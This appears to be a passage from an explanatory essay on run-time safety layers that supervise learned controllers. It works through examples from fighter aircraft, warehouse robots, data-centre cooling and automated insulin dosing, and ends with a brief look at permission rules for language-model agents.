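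A model's own confidence is not independent evidence. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, points out that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data differ from the training data, which is when a check matters most. The paper also cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

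### Shields that block unsafe actions

In reinforcement learning, developers can subtract from a controller's reward whenever it does something dangerous, but the controller then has to make the mistake to learn from it, and a large reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. A shield is a set of rules that blocks unsafe actions before the controller can carry them out, and it can work during training as well as in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) mentions shields that enforce rules written in temporal logic, the kind of language that PerceMon uses to check detections.

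A shield has to look further ahead than the next step. Suppose a forklift is approaching a wall, with four free cells between them. It moves a whole number of cells per step and can change that number by at most one from one step to the next. It moved two cells in the last step.

| Next speed | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Allows it |
| 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Allows it |
| 3 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Blocks it |

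A rule that checked only the next step would allow a speed of 3, because the forklift would still be one cell short of the wall. On the following step it would have to move at least two cells, so it would hit the wall. With the shield, slowing down by one is always allowed after an allowed move, so the controller never runs out of safe actions. As in a car, the guarantee depends on the forklift braking as well as assumed. On a wet floor, the forklift might need two steps to slow down by one, and then even a speed of 2 would take it into the wall.

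Some evidence suggests that correcting actions works better than penalising them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling controller that first learned by imitation; software then corrected its actions. This led to far fewer temperature violations than adjusting the reward did, though part of the gain may have come from the imitation.

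### Control barrier functions in one dimension

The forklift chooses between separate actions. For a continuous command, such as a rate of descent, engineers often use a control barrier function, whose value is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The safety rule limits how fast this value may fall, and the limit tightens as the value approaches zero.

Suppose a drone must stay above 100 m. The barrier function *h* is its height minus 100 m, and the rule is

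d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a constant, here 0.5 per second. The drone may therefore descend at no more than half its remaining margin per second. The table shows what happens if the learned controller requests a descent of 8 m/s.

| Height | Fastest permitted descent | Command after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 10 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 110 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 102 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 100 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

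If the drone always descends as fast as the rule allows, its margin halves every 1.4 seconds and never reaches zero. The rule does not restrict the controller at 120 m, then restricts it gradually as the margin shrinks. A Simplex design would instead switch to a backup controller at some point. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses this difference to divide the field.

The example assumes that the drone can change its rate of descent at once. If it can slow its descent by only 2 m/s each second, it needs 25 m to level out from 10 m/s, so it would break through the floor if it started levelling out at 120 m. The barrier function has to allow for what the machine can physically do, and the main difficulty is designing one that does this for a complex machine.

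### Aircraft, which cannot stop

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, dealt with this problem by simulating a backup manoeuvre. Their software, Guardrails, repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn now. The smallest margin to any limit during that turn serves as *h*. The software then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup a share of

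e^(−*βh*),

where *β* is a constant. With an invented *β* of 0.1 per metre, the backup's share is 5% at a margin of 30 m, 61% at 5 m and 100% at zero.

The team tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft). Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 tests succeeded, although in some the measured load factor exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. This happened because the software limited only the commanded load factor, and the aircraft overshot the command. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Stronger intervention would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

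An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its turning radius takes the place of a braking distance. At 200 m/s, a level turn at the test's limit of 4 g has a radius of about 1.05 km. At 2 g, the radius would be 2.35 km, and the aircraft would have to start turning away from a boundary more than twice as early. A stricter load limit therefore makes the position limit harder to meet. The simulated turn leaves out wind and changes in airspeed, yet the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Anyone relying on the guarantee would need to monitor wind and airspeed.

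A human flew all these tests, so they don't show how Guardrails would handle a learned pilot. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but the proof also requires that the supervised controller's command not jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. A network that chooses between separate manoeuvres can violate that condition.

Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It describes run-time assurance, in which a monitor restricts a component during operation, as an alternative to assuring the component during its design. It covers functions that developers did not build to traditional aerospace standards, which would include most neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including staff from Boeing and the US aviation regulator FAA, explain the reasoning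 for a revision of the standard. Its title mentioned only unmanned aircraft at that stage and had broadened to aircraft systems by 2021.

The best results in operational use come from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which also supervises human pilots. It locates the aircraft by GPS and compares its projected path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes what was then the system's fourth confirmed save.

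Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions. Both organisations helped to develop the system, but a pilot surviving after losing consciousness in a dive is itself strong evidence that it works. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

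Auto GCAS has an easier task than a car's obstacle monitor because mountains don't move and surveyors have already mapped them, so the check needs no learned perception. It can also wait until the last instant, which keeps false alarms rare. According to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. A car that waited that long would depend on a much less certain estimate of where the obstacle is.

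Even this check can be disabled by the same fault as the aircraft it protects. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026, before its air force had fitted Auto GCAS to the fleet. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te warns against blaming the crash on the missing system. Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

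### Robots and the distance to a person

Traditional factory robots shut down when a person comes too close, as eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* (2026) explains. This is safe but often stops work. Speed and separation rules are less restrictive because they let the robot move as long as it can stop before a person reaches it.

The required distance between a robot and a person is the sum of the distances they travel before the robot stops. A mobile robot that moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s² stops after 1.2 seconds and 1.05 m. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 m in that time, so the robot needs a distance of 3 m. At 0.5 m/s, it needs only 1 m, so it can slow down as people approach instead of shutting down. The rule is simple, but it depends on detecting people, which is increasingly done with learned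 models.

NVIDIA (2026) launched Halos for Robotics in June, extending its safety system for vehicles to industrial and humanoid robots. In one part of the system, learned perception software uses cameras mounted around the worksite to track people and machines, and turns their movements into events, such as a worker entering a marked area. A rule-based decision maker then stops the robot, changes its speed or temporarily mutes its onboard safety functions. The decision maker is a finite state machine (a program with a fixed list of states and transitions) and runs on hardware isolated from the main AI computer.

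NVIDIA illustrates the muting with an automated forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors wrongly detect cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the decision maker mutes the onboard safety system so the forklift can work at full speed. The decision maker reactivates the system when a worker enters the area. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, poor light and images unlike the training data, and its alarm also restores the onboard safety functions.

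Muting breaks the rule that the learned part may only add caution. If the camera network misses a worker, muting removes a protection that might have detected them. The monitor for poor images helps, but the network can still miss a person in a clear image, or someone already inside the trailer and out of the cameras' view.

The software also discards events that arrive too late, so a delayed report of a worker's entry might never restore the protection. It would be safer to let the muting expire after a fraction of a second unless fresh images renew it. At the speeds above, the forklift and the worker get 3.1 m closer with every second of delay.

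A less drastic design would keep a short-range stop active at all times and use the cameras only to raise the speed limit. This would slow the loading, and slow loading is the problem NVIDIA set out to solve. NVIDIA promises higher throughput and more reliable safety coverage but gives no measurements of either. It reports that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept for trailer loading.

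A forklift stays still when its power is cut, but a humanoid robot falls over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. The humanoid's fallback therefore has to keep the balance controller running. If that controller is also learned, the fallback depends on the same kind of component that the safety check was supposed to guard against.

### Cooling, where the old rules are the fallback

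Cooling leaves the most room for error of the four cases, because conditions change over minutes and the plant already has a working set of rules. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google's neural networks predicted every five minutes how possible settings would affect energy use. The software discarded settings with low-confidence predictions and those that broke the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings against a second set of limits. If the system violated a limit anyway, it moved smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could return to the old rules at any time.

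Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar method at a university and in a mixed-use commercial building. They distinguish limits on actions from limits on later sensor readings. The software could guarantee the 59 limits on actions, such as the permitted range of a temperature setting, because it chose the actions itself. The other 24 limits applied to sensor readings that it could only predict.

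For each decision, the software tested 100,000 candidate actions. Several networks predicted the highest or lowest value that each reading with a limit would reach, and the software used a multiple of the spread between their predictions as a safety margin. For example, if water in a pipe may not exceed 8 °C and the networks predict a high of 7.4 °C on average, the software accepts the action with a margin of 0.4 °C but rejects it with a margin of 0.8 °C.

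The controller is more cautious when its networks disagree, but all of them learned from the same data and may agree on a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues found such a case, in which the old rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so networks trained on that data often ignored the proposed action entirely. A filter based on these networks would accept every action or reject every action. They discovered this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

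The controller saved about 9% and 13% of energy at the two sites, in three months of tests that alternated daily between it and the existing rules. It kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the old rules did. Both violated some limits, partly because the limits were too tight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as the main evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that it consists of two field experiments rather than a lasting, broad rollout.

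Other reported savings are larger. Google put its savings at about 30% in 2018, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites 14% to 21% from a controller that Zhan and colleagues described in 2025 and that ran in a production data centre. Uptime Institute cautions in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings elsewhere. They also measure energy use and not safety, so a controller could save 20% while running closer to its temperature limits than before.

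### Insulin, where harm comes after the decision

Automated insulin dosing combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and software that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Most systems in use rely largely on a hand-built model of how glucose responds and adapt its settings to the wearer, so only part of the controller is learned. Fixed rules cap the dose and suspend the pump when glucose is low or likely to become low.

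Suspension stops new insulin but can't remove what the body has already received, which continues to act for several hours. A useful cap therefore applies to all the insulin still active:

(current glucose − lowest acceptable glucose) / fall in glucose per unit.

Suppose the wearer's glucose is 190 mg/dL, the lower limit is 70, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. Ignoring food and the glucose that the liver releases, the cap is then three units, which should bring glucose down to 70. But exercise can make insulin more effective. If each unit lowers glucose by 60 instead, three units would bring it down to a life-threatening 10 mg/dL, unless the wearer eats sugar in time.

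The fall in glucose per unit of insulin plays the same role as the friction coefficient in a braking rule. The pump has no sensor for it, and its true value becomes apparent only after the dose has begun to work. A cautious cap would assume the strongest plausible effect of insulin, which limits the dose to two units in this example. Glucose would then be higher on ordinary days.

Suspension is also safe only for a limited time, because a person with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for too long can develop a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The usual design has just one glucose sensor, so if it reads too high, the controller gives too much insulin and the suspension rule doesn't stop it. Clinical trials have found that automated dosing keeps glucose in the target range for more of the day than ordinary pump treatment, but they evaluate the whole system and can't isolate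 what the caps and suspensions contribute.

Delay also caused problems in cooling control. Luo and colleagues did not let their controller choose the order in which the chillers switched on. Operators can change this order only every few weeks and must balance the machines' running times over a similar period, so the controller would have had to predict weeks ahead.

### Limits that nobody can write down

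A rule layer also needs someone to write the rules. The building managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they could not list every limit in advance because they had never needed to express their knowledge so exactly. Some of the limits they chose conflicted, leaving no permitted action, and the team had to work out with them which ones were necessary. A building can go back to its old rules while people resolve such a conflict, but a moving car with no permitted action needs a fallback immediately.

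Software agents built on language models are the hardest case. Such an agent can read files, run programs and send messages. Fixed permission rules can limit these actions effectively, for example by confining the agent to one folder, blocking payments above a set amount or requiring a person's approval before it deletes anything. But much of the possible harm depends on meaning and context. A permitted email can contain a harmless answer or a customer's medical history, and deleting a file can clear out a duplicate or destroy the only copy. No simple measurement separates these cases the way distance separates a safe gap from an unsafe one. A second language model could judge the content, but it would also be learned and might fail in the same ways as the agent. Fixed rules therefore work best for blocking actions that are dangerous whatever their purpose, and for keeping other actions reversible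 until someone has reviewed them.

The table applies the six conditions to the four physical controllers. For robots, it refers to a speed and separation rule combined with NVIDIA's worksite cameras.

| Condition | Aircraft | Robots | Cooling | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler check | Yes, for terrain and altitude | Yes for the distance rule, no for detecting people | Yes for fixed limits, no for predicted readings | Yes |
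| Learned part only adds caution | Yes, if the limits are fixed | No, cameras can mute onboard safety | Yes for fixed limits | Yes for fixed caps, no if the system learns the cap |
| Independent evidence | Partly, the terrain map is separate but the computer may be shared | Partly, muting relies on the cameras | Partly, the same networks predict energy use and violations | No, one glucose sensor |
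| Safe action in time | Only with enough height, speed and room to turn | Yes for wheeled robots, uncertain for humanoids | Usually, the old rules take over | Only before the dose |
| Conditions watched | Partly, the tested model left out wind and airspeed | Partly, a monitor checks image quality | Partly, sensors drift | Partly, exercise changes the effect of insulin |
| Intervention names its rule | Possible, but blending has no clear starting point | Possible, from the state machine's log | Possible, but conflicting limits are hard to untangle | Possible, by logging each cap and suspension |
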